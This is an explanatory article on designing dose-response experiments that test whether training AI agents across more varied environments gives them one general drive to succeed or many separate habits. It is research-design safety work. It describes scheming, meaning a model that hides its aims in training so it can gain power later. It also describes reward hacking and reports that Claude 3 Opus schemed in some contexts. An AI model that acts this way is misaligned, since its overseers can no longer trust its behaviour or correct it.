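# Dose-response experiments on environment diversity and unified goals in AI agents

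## What are these experiments meant to find out?

A dose-response experiment on environment diversity tests how broad training affects the motives of an AI agent, a system that takes actions toward some end instead of only answering questions. Researchers train copies of one starting model on different numbers of task settings, then watch how the copies behave on a kind of task that none of them has met. Some researchers expect an agent with enough varied practice to acquire a single general drive to succeed. Others expect it to acquire many habits, each good for the situations where the agent learned it. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the whole design to an agent's goals yet, so the evidence comes from studies that each supply a part of it.

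### Training by reward

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system improves by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe how it works for language models. The model attempts a task using a given set of actions, and a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The grader is usually a program, such as a set of software tests, or another language model that marks the work against a list of criteria. The training process then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the strategies behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

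An environment consists of the actions available to an agent and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. Barber and Denain's examples include a code repository with failing tests, a copy of the Airbnb website in which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing, and a copy of Excel in which it must build a pivot table. They acknowledge that usage varies. They count the grader as part of the task, whereas the older reinforcement learning tradition counts the reward as part of the environment. The older definition suits experiments on goals better, because in those experiments a new environment needs its own standard of success as well as its own rules and actions.

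Training produces a policy, a rule that determines what the agent does based on what it observes. The policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. For an agent with many jobs, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets the aim as a single policy that earns high expected reward across diverse environments and tasks, where each task *g* has its own reward function *r<sub>g</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) for the action taken at time *t*. This aim specifies only the reward the policy should earn, not what goals it should have or whether it should have any. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on AI systems that might feign good behaviour during training, notes that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely, but that it remains an open question which internal objectives, if any, this creates.

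Transfer is the change, for better or worse, in how an agent performs or behaves on tasks it did not train on. According to *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents typically fail to generalize even to settings slightly different from the training environment. Training on a family of related environments helps, but mainly with other, very similar environments, and it often lowers performance somewhat on each individual environment.

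### One agent, two explanations

Suppose a company trains an agent in three environments. In the first, it repairs software in a code repository and earns reward when the tests pass. In the second, it shops on a simulated website and earns reward for buying the item a customer described. In the third, it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each stands on a marked square. This agent is hypothetical, but its training is fairly typical. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) covers language-model agents in a simulated shop called WebShop and in search, household and crafting environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) covers agents that train in a single domain, such as WebShop or Sokoban, and are then tested in others.

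After training, the agent does well in all three environments. One explanation is that it has a unified success drive, a single disposition to find out what counts as success and pursue it in every kind of task. Such an agent would use its knowledge of code, shops and boxes for this one purpose. It would look for the tests in the repository because they decide the outcome. In the shop it would work out which features of the item the customer cares about, and in the puzzle it would plan backwards from the marked squares.

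The other explanation is that the agent has a collection of heuristics, each triggered by a particular context. A failing test triggers one routine, in which the agent opens the file named in the error message, changes the line and runs the tests again. A search box triggers another, in which it types the customer's words, filters by price, checks the options and buys. A grid with boxes in it triggers a third, in which it keeps the boxes out of corners. The routines are connected only by being in the same network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects for some motives over others, gives the example of an agent that picks up litter. If grabbing nearby trash leads to high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whichever circuits produced the grabbing, even if those circuits don't represent a clean room or reward.

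In the three training environments, both kinds of agent can take exactly the same actions. When they do, they earn the same scores, and because the updates depend on the scores, training doesn't favour either one. Speed may make a small difference. Carlsmith notes that a trader with good rules of thumb for the bond market will often beat one who reasons out every trade, although the same rules would fail elsewhere. He also gives a simpler example of the same ambiguity, in which trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only gold things in training, a model that wants coins and a model that wants anything gold behave alike. In a setting where gold cupcakes are easier to get, the first model still goes for coins and the second goes for cupcakes. Researchers call the second outcome goal misgeneralisation, in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues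 a goal other than the intended one.

The invented agent needs a similar situation, in which different goals would lead it to act differently. Suppose it runs a simulated greenhouse, where it can open vents, set the heating and water the beds. After thirty simulated days, its reward depends on the weight of the tomatoes. Its only instruction is to run the greenhouse well. It may open a folder containing the records and scores of earlier runs, but has no obvious need to. The task is structurally novel because the rules, the actions and the source of reward all differ from those in training. A web shop with new colours and product names would not be structurally novel.

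An agent with a unified drive should look for the standard of success. It might read the old records, or water two beds differently and compare them, and once it learned that success is judged by weight, it would aim for weight. An agent made of habits has no habit that fits the task. It may do very little, or a chance resemblance may trigger a habit. For example, it might see an error in the control program's log and spend the month repairing code while the plants dry out. But if it started as a capable language model, it may well do a decent job from general knowledge of gardening and never look into how the run is scored. The weight of the tomatoes is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a skilled agent without the drive can beat a clumsy agent that has it, and whether the agent looked for the standard of success is stronger evidence.

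These are two extremes, and a real agent will probably match neither. Carlsmith similarly contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal and the machinery for pursuing it are separate parts, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of locally activated heuristics, impulses and desires. He treats the difference as a spectrum and suspects that humans sit somewhere in the middle. A person can reason through an unfamiliar task, yet may not want a cookie until they see the jar. AI systems can fall in between too. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model, found by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that cares about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading) when it writes code but behaves as intended in chat. A motive that applies to coding in general is broader than a single habit but narrower than a drive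 active everywhere. So it makes sense to measure goal unification, the degree to which one drive, rather than many separate habits, explains what an agent does across tasks.

### Why the answer matters

AI companies are already widening the range of environments they train on. Barber and Denain describe an expansion from mathematics and coding to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and they cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The companies do this to make their models more capable. If variety also unifies the models' motives, for instance because old habits fail in each unfamiliar environment, the companies are producing that effect whether or not they intend it.

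Of the motives a model might have, Carlsmith worries most about scheming. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems, and hides its real aims in the meantime. He lists three prerequisites. The model must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode, which is the period whose consequences training actively pressures it to attend to. And it must believe that scoring well now will give it, or other AIs, more power to bring about what it cares about. Carlsmith's gut estimate is a roughly 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on diverse, long-running, real-world tasks.

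A schemer behaves well in the repository, the shop and the puzzle because doing so serves a goal outside all of them. It has to weigh its good conduct in each place against that one goal, so that it can drop the conduct when an opportunity comes. It is hard to see how a bundle of fixed habits could do this. Carlsmith similarly suggests, without pressing the point, that scheming may require a cleaner sort of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. His example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts flexibly to win, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to count as a schemer.

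Tangled motives may also make agents worse at scheming, because an agent whose values and skills are mixed together cannot simply apply its skills to a goal it does not share. Carlsmith imagines two men who apply for work on a factory farm, an animal-rights advocate who plans to donate his wages to animal welfare and a man who loves the tasks themselves. The advocate would probably do the job less well, however hard he tried, because his compassion would interfere.

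However, unified drives and scheming are only loosely linked. A drive can operate in every environment without extending past the end of any episode. For example, an agent might want only the best score on each task it meets. Carlsmith distinguishes such agents from schemers and finds them less frightening, partly because they should reveal themselves in a test that openly rewards bad behaviour. An agent with a patchwork of motives can also scheme. When Carlsmith wrote in 2023, he knew of no case of scheming that had arisen naturally. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a later one, in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus schemes on behalf of animal welfare in some contexts about animals and on behalf of long-run harmlessness in certain others, though it rarely schemes in general. Evidence of a unified drive would therefore make scheming easier to imagine without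 establishing it. Evidence of scattered habits would be only partly reassuring, since humans, as Carlsmith observes, have messy motives and can still seek power.

### Why several doses and not one

Pharmacologists typically study how an effect depends on dose by giving different amounts of a drug to different groups. In *Analgesic effect of oral ibuprofen 400, 600, and 800 mg*, Lyngstad, Skjelbred and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 350 patients in pain after wisdom-tooth surgery to a placebo, one of three doses of ibuprofen, or another painkiller. The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 at intervals for six hours, and the researchers added up the ratings. The mean total was 89.0 on placebo, 59.4 at 400 mg, 50.1 at 600 mg and 48.0 at 800 mg. The three ibuprofen groups did not differ significantly, and earlier trials had found a clear gain in pain relief between 50 and 400 mg. Together,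 these results show pain relief rising with dose and then levelling off at around 400 mg.

If the researchers had tested only placebo and 800 mg, they would have learned that ibuprofen relieves pain, but not that half that dose brings most of the relief. The US drug regulator's guideline for companies, *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (FDA, 1994), states the general rule that comparing a single dose with placebo can test whether there is an effect but "cannot define the dose-response relationship". It recommends testing at least two doses besides the placebo, preferably more, over as wide a range as is practical, because companies too often discover at the end of a trial that every dose they chose lay on the flat part of the curve.

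In the experiments on AI agents, the dose is environment diversity, meaning both how many environments an agent trains on and how much they differ in kind. The response is transfer, or some sign of goal pursuit, on structurally novel tasks. Suppose an agent trained on three hundred environments does much better on such tasks than one trained on three. The benefit may have levelled off after ten environments, grown steadily throughout, or stayed near zero up to a hundred and then risen sharply. Testing only three and three hundred environments can't distinguish these curves. They may have quite different implications for whether the agent has acquired a drive, although which shape would favour which hypothesis is in dispute.

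Comparing one agent before and after it goes through fifty extra environments has another flaw. The agent has usually also had more training, so a change in its behavior could come from the environments or from the training. The FDA guideline describes a similar problem in trials where every patient moves up through a series of rising doses. Investigators then cannot separate the effect of a higher dose from the effect of more time on the drug. The solution is to compare agents that share a starting model, training method and training budget and differ only in their environments.

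A smooth dose-response curve can still be misleading. In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued that the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked per day "adds a very great deal" to the fact that smokers die of it more often than non-smokers. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020) are more cautious in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, because a dose-response pattern easily arises from confounding, in which some third factor influences both the dose and the outcome. Drug researchers guard against this by assigning doses at random, and AI researchers can go further and set the dose themselves. Even then, varied training may make an agent better at nearly everything, so a measure meant to detect a drive can rise with the dose when only the agent's skill has grown.

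## How is an experiment on environment diversity built?

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, used most of this design to study reasoning skill instead of goals. They wrote 400 small programs, called environments, that each generate problems of a single type, such as sorting a list or completing a Sudoku grid, and score the answers. They set aside 50 at random for testing. They built sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, and trained a copy of the same language model on each set with the same method and settings. Each copy then attempted 2,500 problems, 50 from each test environment. They ran this experiment on four different starting models.

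An experiment on goals needs the same parts: a starting model, a series of doses, a training budget, held-out tasks, an outcome to measure, and enough repeats to tell an effect from luck. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count as the dose and what the copies of the model should have in common.

### What the dose counts

Training an agent on "a thousand environments" can mean a thousand instances of one environment, a thousand goals under one set of rules, or a thousand sets of rules, which are very different doses of diversity.

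In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) varied the number of instances. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on other levels of the same game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. Such an agent has learned the game and not just its training levels, but the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a different game, because the controls and aim stay the same across levels.

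Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish the other two doses. They define an environment as an executable set of rules,

*E* = (*S*, *A*, *T*, *O*, Ω, *Y*).

Here *S* is the set of possible world states, *A* the available actions, *T* how actions change the state, *O* the possible observations, Ω the process that turns states into observations, and *Y* the feedback, such as scores or test results. A task inside an environment consists of a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a check for success. Task scaling adds tasks while the rules stay fixed, whereas environment scaling adds sets of rules that differ in a way the agent can notice.

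In a simulated web shop, "buy a red kettle for under $30" and "find the cheapest hiking boots in size 9" are two tasks in one environment, but a shop where the agent bids against other buyers and earns its reward from the resale price is a new environment. For borderline cases, Zhang and colleagues ask whether the method produces a working environment with changed rules that agents can use repeatedly, or only more goals and recorded attempts within the old one.

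By this definition, a count of environments can mislead. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the model always reads a problem, writes an answer and receives a score between −1 and 1 from a program. Sorting and Sudoku have different rules, but the actions and the form of the feedback are the same, so moving from 1 to 256 such environments is arguably closer to task scaling. *InternBootcamp* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar experiment on up to 512 types of reasoning problem and did call it task scaling.

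Academic researchers, like people in the industry, disagree about whether the reward is part of the environment. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, count only states, actions and transitions as the environment and put the reward function in the task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, count everything outside the agent, including feedback and the behaviour of users and other agents. For experiments on goals, the choice of definition matters less than whether the source of reward varies. An agent that meets two hundred sets of mechanics but always earns its score in the same way gets little practice at finding out what counts as success.

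It would therefore make sense to report the numbers of instances, goals, rule sets and reward sources separately, and researchers could also vary them separately. Zhang and colleagues recommend collections of environments in which researchers can change one component while the others stay fixed. In the web shop, one series of doses could keep the pages and buttons the same and change only what earns reward, such as a low price, a close match or a fast purchase. Another could keep the reward the same and change the buttons.

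### The budget cannot match in every respect

Matched agents differ only in their environments, so they need the same training budget. This can mean at least two things, such as the same number of episodes in each environment or the same total number of episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. If an agent trains on *k* environments with *n* episodes in each, its total is *N* = *k* × *n*. When *k* goes up, either *n* must fall or *N* must rise.

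For each update of the model's weights, Zeng and colleagues use 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 2,048 episodes. Five hundred updates would use 1,024,000 episodes. The table applies that figure to three doses.

| Environments | Episodes per environment, with the total fixed at 1,024,000 | Total episodes, with 4,000 per environment | Total episodes, with 64,000 per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
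| 1 | 1,024,000 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 1,024,000 |
| 256 | 4,000 | 1,024,000 | 16,384,000 |

With total practice fixed, the most diverse agent gets 1/256 as much practice in each environment as the least diverse one. If it transfers poorly, diversity may be useless, or the agent may never have learned any of its environments properly. If it transfers well, this may be because it avoided too much practice in one environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports that scores in the training domain rise during training while scores in unseen environments fall, so an agent that spends a million episodes on multiplication may do worse elsewhere than one that stopped early.

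Fixing the number of episodes per environment avoids this, but the most diverse agent then gets 256 times as much training as the least diverse one. Low doses can also be too small to have much effect. At 4,000 episodes per environment, the agent with one environment receives about two updates, so it is almost the same as the starting model. Raising the number to 64,000 solves this but requires sixteen times as many episodes at the top dose.

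In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the experiment with a model that sees puzzles and games as images. First they fixed the total at 7,680 training samples, which gives 384 samples per environment in a set of 20 and would give 48 in a set of 160. Then they gave every environment 256 samples, so the total grew from 5,120 with 20 environments to 40,960 with 160. Success on held-out environments did not rise steadily in either version. In the second, it rose and then fell even though the number of samples per environment stayed constant, so having fewer samples in each environment cannot fully explain the fall. The researchers acknowledge that some environments may still have had too little training.

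Researchers can make both comparisons with less compute by saving copies of each agent during training and testing them all. The agent with 16 environments has had 4,000 episodes per environment after 64,000 of its 1,024,000 episodes. A copy saved at that point has had as much practice per environment as the finished 256-environment agent, and the finished 16-environment agent has had as many episodes in total. If the more diverse agent transfers better in both comparisons, neither extra training nor less practice per environment is enough to explain the advantage.

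Agents given equal numbers of episodes can still receive unequal amounts of training, since an episode in a web shop takes many steps and a multiplication problem takes one answer. The training method can also treat narrow and broad agents differently. Li and colleagues discard problems on which every attempt is entirely right or entirely wrong, since the model can't learn from these, and keep generating until the batch is full. With only eight types of problem, the model soon produced so many useless batches that Li and colleagues stopped those runs at update 300, short of the 500-update limit for all runs. Zeng and colleagues keep their problems useful by raising an environment's difficulty whenever the model solves 90% of the problems at the current level. As a result, an agent with one environment probably ends up practising on much harder problems than an agent that divides its time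 among 256, so difficulty would change along with diversity.

### Which environments go into each set

Zeng and colleagues use nested sets, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. The smallest contains only multiplication. The set of 4 adds division, sorting and a number game, the set of 16 adds twelve more environments, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the set of 256 adds another 240. Because no environment is ever removed, a drop in transfer at a larger set cannot come from losing a useful environment. But each step changes both the number of environments and which ones are included. If transfer rises sharply between 4 and 16, a single series of nested sets cannot show whether the cause is the greater variety or one added environment that teaches an unusually useful skill.

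The alternative is to draw a new random set at each size. Li and colleagues drew sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 from a pool of 704, and at size 8 they averaged the results of four different sets. Repeated draws show how much the results depend on which environments are drawn. With only one draw at a given size, the result also reflects the chance selection of environments, and the sets at different sizes may have little in common.

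Luck in which environments are drawn can have a large effect. Zhu and colleagues compared two sets of 30 environments with the same number of training samples. They drew one set at random, spread evenly over human-assigned categories, and chose the other to cover many different skills with little overlap or conflict. On held-out environments, the random set improved on the starting model by 2.2% in relative terms and the chosen set by 40.3%. Training on all 170 available environments gave a 7.5% improvement. With differences this large between sets of the same size, a curve based on one draw per size could easily slope the wrong way.

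Small random sets of environments also vary more than large ones. A set of eight could consist entirely of number puzzles, while any two sets of 512 from a pool of 704 must share at least 320 environments, and share about 372 on average. Results for the largest sets will therefore look consistent partly because the sets overlap so much, which doesn't show that another pool would give the same answer.

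A good compromise is to build several nested chains, each adding environments in a different random order. Comparing the steps within a chain shows the effect of adding environments, and comparing chains shows how much the order matters. However, this design takes a lot of computing time. Zeng and colleagues put a single run at roughly 350 to 1,500 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Five chains with four doses each would need 20 runs, or between 7,000 and 30,000 hours, for one starting model.

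### How to show that a test task is new

Environments held out at random can still be structurally similar to the training environments. In one of the 50 that Zeng and colleagues held out, the model has to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In one from the largest training set, it has to count such trees. The held-out CountdownClose and SkyscraperPuzzle also resemble the training environments CountdownEqual and SkyscraperSumPuzzle.

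Similarity between test and training environments matters more as the dose rises. If a test environment has exactly one close relative among the other 399, and the training sets are drawn at random, that relative is in a set of 16 about 4% of the time and in a set of 256 about 64% of the time. Transfer could then grow with the dose because the test tasks become more familiar, even if the agent learns nothing general.

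The remedy is to sort the environments into families first, then hold out whole families for the test. For example, if the test includes spanning tree problems, training should include no problems about networks. Li and colleagues removed only the individual training problems that also appeared in their test, and allowed the same categories of task in both.

The next step is to compare each test task with the training environments on rules, actions and source of reward. The greenhouse from the earlier example differs from its agent's training environments on all three. The held-out puzzles of Zeng and colleagues differ from the training puzzles only in their rules, if at all, because the model still acts by writing an answer and a program still scores it.

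Since such judgements are partly subjective, it helps to measure the distance from each test task to its nearest training environment, and to do so separately for each dose. Zhang and colleagues define a distance based on what an agent would experience:

*d*(*E*, *E*′) = sup<sub>π∈Π</sub> *D*( *P*(*z*<sub>1:*H*</sub> | π, *E*), *P*(*z*<sub>1:*H*</sub> | π, *E*′) ).

Each *z* records the observation, action and feedback at one step, and *H* is the number of steps. Π is a collection of probing policies, and *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In practice, the experimenter runs each policy in both environments, compares the resulting records, and keeps the largest difference (the "sup"). A distance of zero means that every probing policy produces the same distribution of records in both environments, even if their code is very different.

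However, similar rules don't guarantee easy transfer. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) studied environments with the same states and actions, nearly identical rewards and transitions, and one policy that does almost as well as possible in all of them from the starting state. They proved that in the worst case no algorithm can efficiently learn to generalise across these environments. Efficient learning becomes possible if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state, at least when the environments share deterministic transitions. So transfer depends on whether the same behaviour works across environments, as well as on whether their rules are similar.

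One could check this by training a specialist on the environment nearest to the test task and then testing it on that task. Zhu and colleagues did something similar, training models on one environment at a time and testing them on others. With the puzzles presented as text, training on small Sudoku grids alone raised success on addition tables from 16.5% to 24.6%. If a specialist already does well on the test task, success there can't show whether an agent has a general drive or an old habit that happens to fit. A modest gain is harder to interpret, because Sudoku may simply have improved the model's reasoning.

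Researchers can also compare environments by their written descriptions, their program code, or the skills they require. Zhu and colleagues argue for skills. They collected 40 attempts at each environment, had the language model GPT-5 break them down into skills such as identifying a target position, and compared the resulting profiles. Their method improved held-out performance by 40.3%, compared with 2.8% when environments were chosen by similarity of description and 19.5% by similarity of code. But their method also avoids environments whose training updates pull the model's weights in opposite directions, and without that check its gain fell to 2.8%, so the comparison does not establish that skills are the best measure of distance.

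### The outcome and the repeats

For skill, the natural outcome to measure is transfer, *R*<sub>test</sub>(π<sub>*k*</sub>) − *R*<sub>test</sub>(π<sub>0</sub>), where *R*<sub>test</sub> is the score on held-out tasks, π<sub>*k*</sub> is the agent trained on *k* environments, and π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model. If tasks are scored on different scales, their scores must first be converted to a common one. Cobbe and colleagues use (*R* − *R*<sub>min</sub>) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>min</sub>), where *R*<sub>min</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub> are roughly the worst and best scores in each game.

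*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which covers agents that face new settings without further training, describes another measure, the generalisation gap. This is the score in the training settings minus the score in the test settings. A small gap is not always a good result, since Cobbe and colleagues found games where it was small only because the agents did badly in both. An experiment on goals also needs a record of behaviour, such as whether the agent in the greenhouse looked for the scoring rule.

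An experiment needs repeats for each source of chance variation. Cobbe and colleagues trained four agents with different random seeds on each set of levels, which shows how much results vary from chance events in training alone. It doesn't show how much results depend on the choice of environments. Measuring that takes repeated draws of environments or several chains.

A large number of test tasks can also make a result look more precise than it is. The 2,500 test problems of Zeng and colleagues come from only 50 environments. If an agent solves 30% of the problems and they are independent, chance in the choice of problems typically shifts that figure by about 0.9 percentage points. If the agent instead solves either all or none of the problems in each environment, the typical shift is about 6.5 points. The actual shift is somewhere between the two. Adding new kinds of task therefore helps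 much more than adding problems of the same kinds when testing whether an agent can handle new kinds of task.

### Starting from a language model

The Procgen agents were trained from scratch, so any skill they had at the end came from the experiment. A language model is pretrained on text about shops, code and greenhouses before it enters its first environment, and this changes several parts of the design.

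Researchers need to test the starting model as a dose of zero and know what training it has already had, because that training may itself have been diverse. ProRL-1.5B-v2, one of the four models that Zeng and colleagues started from, had already been through more than 20,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, science and following instructions. Training it further on multiplication alone hardly makes it a narrow agent. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, another of the four, is a base model without such training, so it gives a cleaner low dose.

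Novelty also becomes harder to establish, because general knowledge of gardening helps in the greenhouse. Researchers could invent rules that contradict that knowledge, such as making the simulated tomatoes grow best in the cold, and run the ordinary greenhouse alongside for comparison. Language-model environments usually state the task in words, so researchers also have to make sure the prompt doesn't explain how the run is scored, which would leave the agent nothing to find out.

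Repeats with new random seeds all start with the same pretraining and other earlier training, so they can't show whether a result is specific to one model. Using several starting models helps, provided they are different. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* used two sizes of one model, Qwen2.5. Zeng and colleagues used four models, but one of them, ProRL-1.5B-v2, was trained from another, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

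## Why might diverse training favour one general drive?

The case for a unified drive starts from what reinforcement learning strengthens, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "cognitive patterns" in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. It could be a routine that opens the file an error message points to, or a line of reasoning about what the grader will check. As with the litter-picking agent, a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward.

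### Several motives can earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a model that judges the work. Three families of motives could earn the maximum. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as lasting influence over how the finished model behaves. A schemer pursues reward as a means to something later, such as power. A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, perhaps one for passing the tests, even faulty ones, and one for pleasing the judge. It earns the maximum only if those motives are balanced correctly.

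Reward therefore does not distinguish among the three. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the situation to Bayesian inference, where a conclusion depends on both the evidence and how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. A single motive that serves every context may take fewer weights to represent than many separate ones, which favours generality, but habits may be quicker, which favours the kludge. The order of events also matters because an agent that loses reward early for a crude exploit may never try a subtler one that would have been rewarded.

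Starting conditions can matter a lot when rewards are equal. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a simulated AI has an aligned pattern, a misaligned pattern and an ineffective one. The first two complete the training task equally often, and whichever starts out more common gains ground on the other throughout training. Training scores look the same either way, but results differ in a new situation where the misaligned pattern fails the task. The model doesn't test the effect of diversity because it contains only one task, and Geodesic lists several tasks as an open extension.

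Diverse training gives the agent more unfamiliar tasks. Suppose the agent with habits for code, shopping and Sokoban starts training on booking train journeys, with reward for short travel times. None of its habits fits, but it may know enough about journeys to guess that faster ones score better. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, each unfamiliar task strengthens the more general motive that led the agent to act on such a guess. They compare this to training a language model on a text, which improves both its memory of that text and its grasp of the general rules of language. The rules gain more overall because other texts strengthen them too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that the general motive need not be a desire for reward on the current episode. An agent that wants each single action to be rewarded, or wants to stay in use, could score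 just as well.

The argument depends on rewards coming from varied sources, which may not happen in training. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward function. If so, one motive for each kind, such as a desire to make tests pass, would be enough.

### Reward need not become the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent doesn't necessarily come to want reward just because training selects for it. In Turner's account, reward makes the computations behind an action more likely to run again. When someone enjoys a pizza, learning strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends. It strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was having one. A robot rewarded for putting away trash in a blue room could in principle think "this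 will lead to reward", but it could also think "this will lead to the wall being blue", and Turner sees no reason to single out the first.

He gives a similar answer to the claim that training must favour agents that aim at reward because they earn the most. Training selects just as strongly for agents that aim at anything that always accompanies reward, which is the same ambiguity as with Carlsmith's gold coins. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce animals that aim to spread them.

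However, Turner's argument is fairly narrow, because it concerns "reward optimizers", which reliably prefer reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. The greenhouse agent could find out how the run is scored, aim for that, and still refuse to press a button that raised its score without producing any tomatoes. It would then have a unified success drive without being a reward optimizer, so Turner's argument doesn't rule out such a drive even if he is right.

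He also partly concedes the point about diversity. If an agent must solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward, whereas each task reinforces its own special skills only in a narrow context. But he adds that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. In 2022 he had not yet analysed language models, which know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He has since said that this prior knowledge makes him less sceptical, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a model into a reward optimizer.

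### A race between two ways of earning reward

Turner's concession leaves open how much diversity would be enough. In *Physics of RL*, Meinke (2026) uses a toy model to try to make that question precise. He and his colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had seen reasoning about reward emerge naturally in training. He wanted to know whether this came from quirks of the training setup or from something more general.

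He sorts an agent's attempts at a task into two kinds. In one kind, the model reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it relies on what it has learned about the environment. The expected reward in environment *i* is then

*R<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* *g<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) *h<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, *g<sub>i</sub>* is the average reward of those attempts, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average reward of the others. Meinke calls *g* the reward-seeking skill and *h* the local skill. The skill gap is positive when *g* is larger than *h*.

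All three quantities change during training. The equations below are a simplified version of his model for a single environment, in which each quantity moves in the direction that raises expected reward. *L*(*p*) stands for the log-odds ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps every value between 0 and 1:

d*L*(*p*)/d*t* = α *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − *h*)

d*L*(*g*)/d*t* = β *p* *g*(1 − *g*)

d*L*(*h*)/d*t* = γ (1 − *p*) *h*(1 − *h*)

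In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common when it earns more than the alternative, but only slowly while it is rare, because few attempts show its advantage. In the other two, each skill grows in proportion to the number of attempts that practise it. The constants α, β and γ, which Meinke calls learnabilities, are the speeds at which each quantity responds to training. Either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so the model can succeed without reward-seeking.

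Suppose the agent trains only in the code repository. It reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, which earn 0.9 on average. The other attempts use a local skill and earn 0.1, and all three learnabilities are equal. Reward-seeking has a large advantage, but the local skill gets 99% of the practice. If the reward-seeking skill stays near 0.9, then in the simplified equations reward-seeking has risen to only 1.1% of attempts by the time the local skill also reaches 0.9. Reward-seeking has no advantage after that, and the agent ends up with a good set of local habits. To become the majority by that point, reward-seeking would have had to start at about 10%.

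According to Meinke, reward-seeking can win in a single environment in two ways. It can start with a lead in skill that the local skill improves too slowly to close, or it can start with no advantage but improve fast enough to overtake it. The second might happen if thinking about the score leads an agent to try strategies it would otherwise overlook. A reply to the post raises the opposite possibility, that context-specific drives make the best strategies easier to notice and learn.

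### What more environments change

With several environments, progress in one can carry over to another. Meinke allows three kinds of transfer. An agent that reasons more about the grader in the repository may also do so in the shop, it may get better at using that reasoning there, and its local skill in one may help in the other. In the simplest case all environments start alike and every pair has the same transfer. The equations then keep the form they have for one environment, but the learnabilities grow. If *c* is the fraction of progress that carries over between any two environments, and every learnability starts at 1, the effective speed with *N* environments is

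1 + (*N* − 1) × *c*.

Suppose reward-seeking reasoning, the general pattern here, transfers at 0.2 and local habits transfer at 0.02. The table shows how the speeds grow. Its last two columns continue the repository example and give the starting share that reward-seeking needs to become the majority before the local skill catches up.

| Environments | Speed of general pattern | Speed of local habit | Starting share needed | Starting share needed if habits don't transfer at all |
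|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 256 | 52 | 6.1 | 1.1% | 0.18% |

With one environment, the general pattern and a habit are learned equally fast. With 256, the general pattern is learned about 8.5 times as fast, so it can start from a much smaller share and still become dominant.

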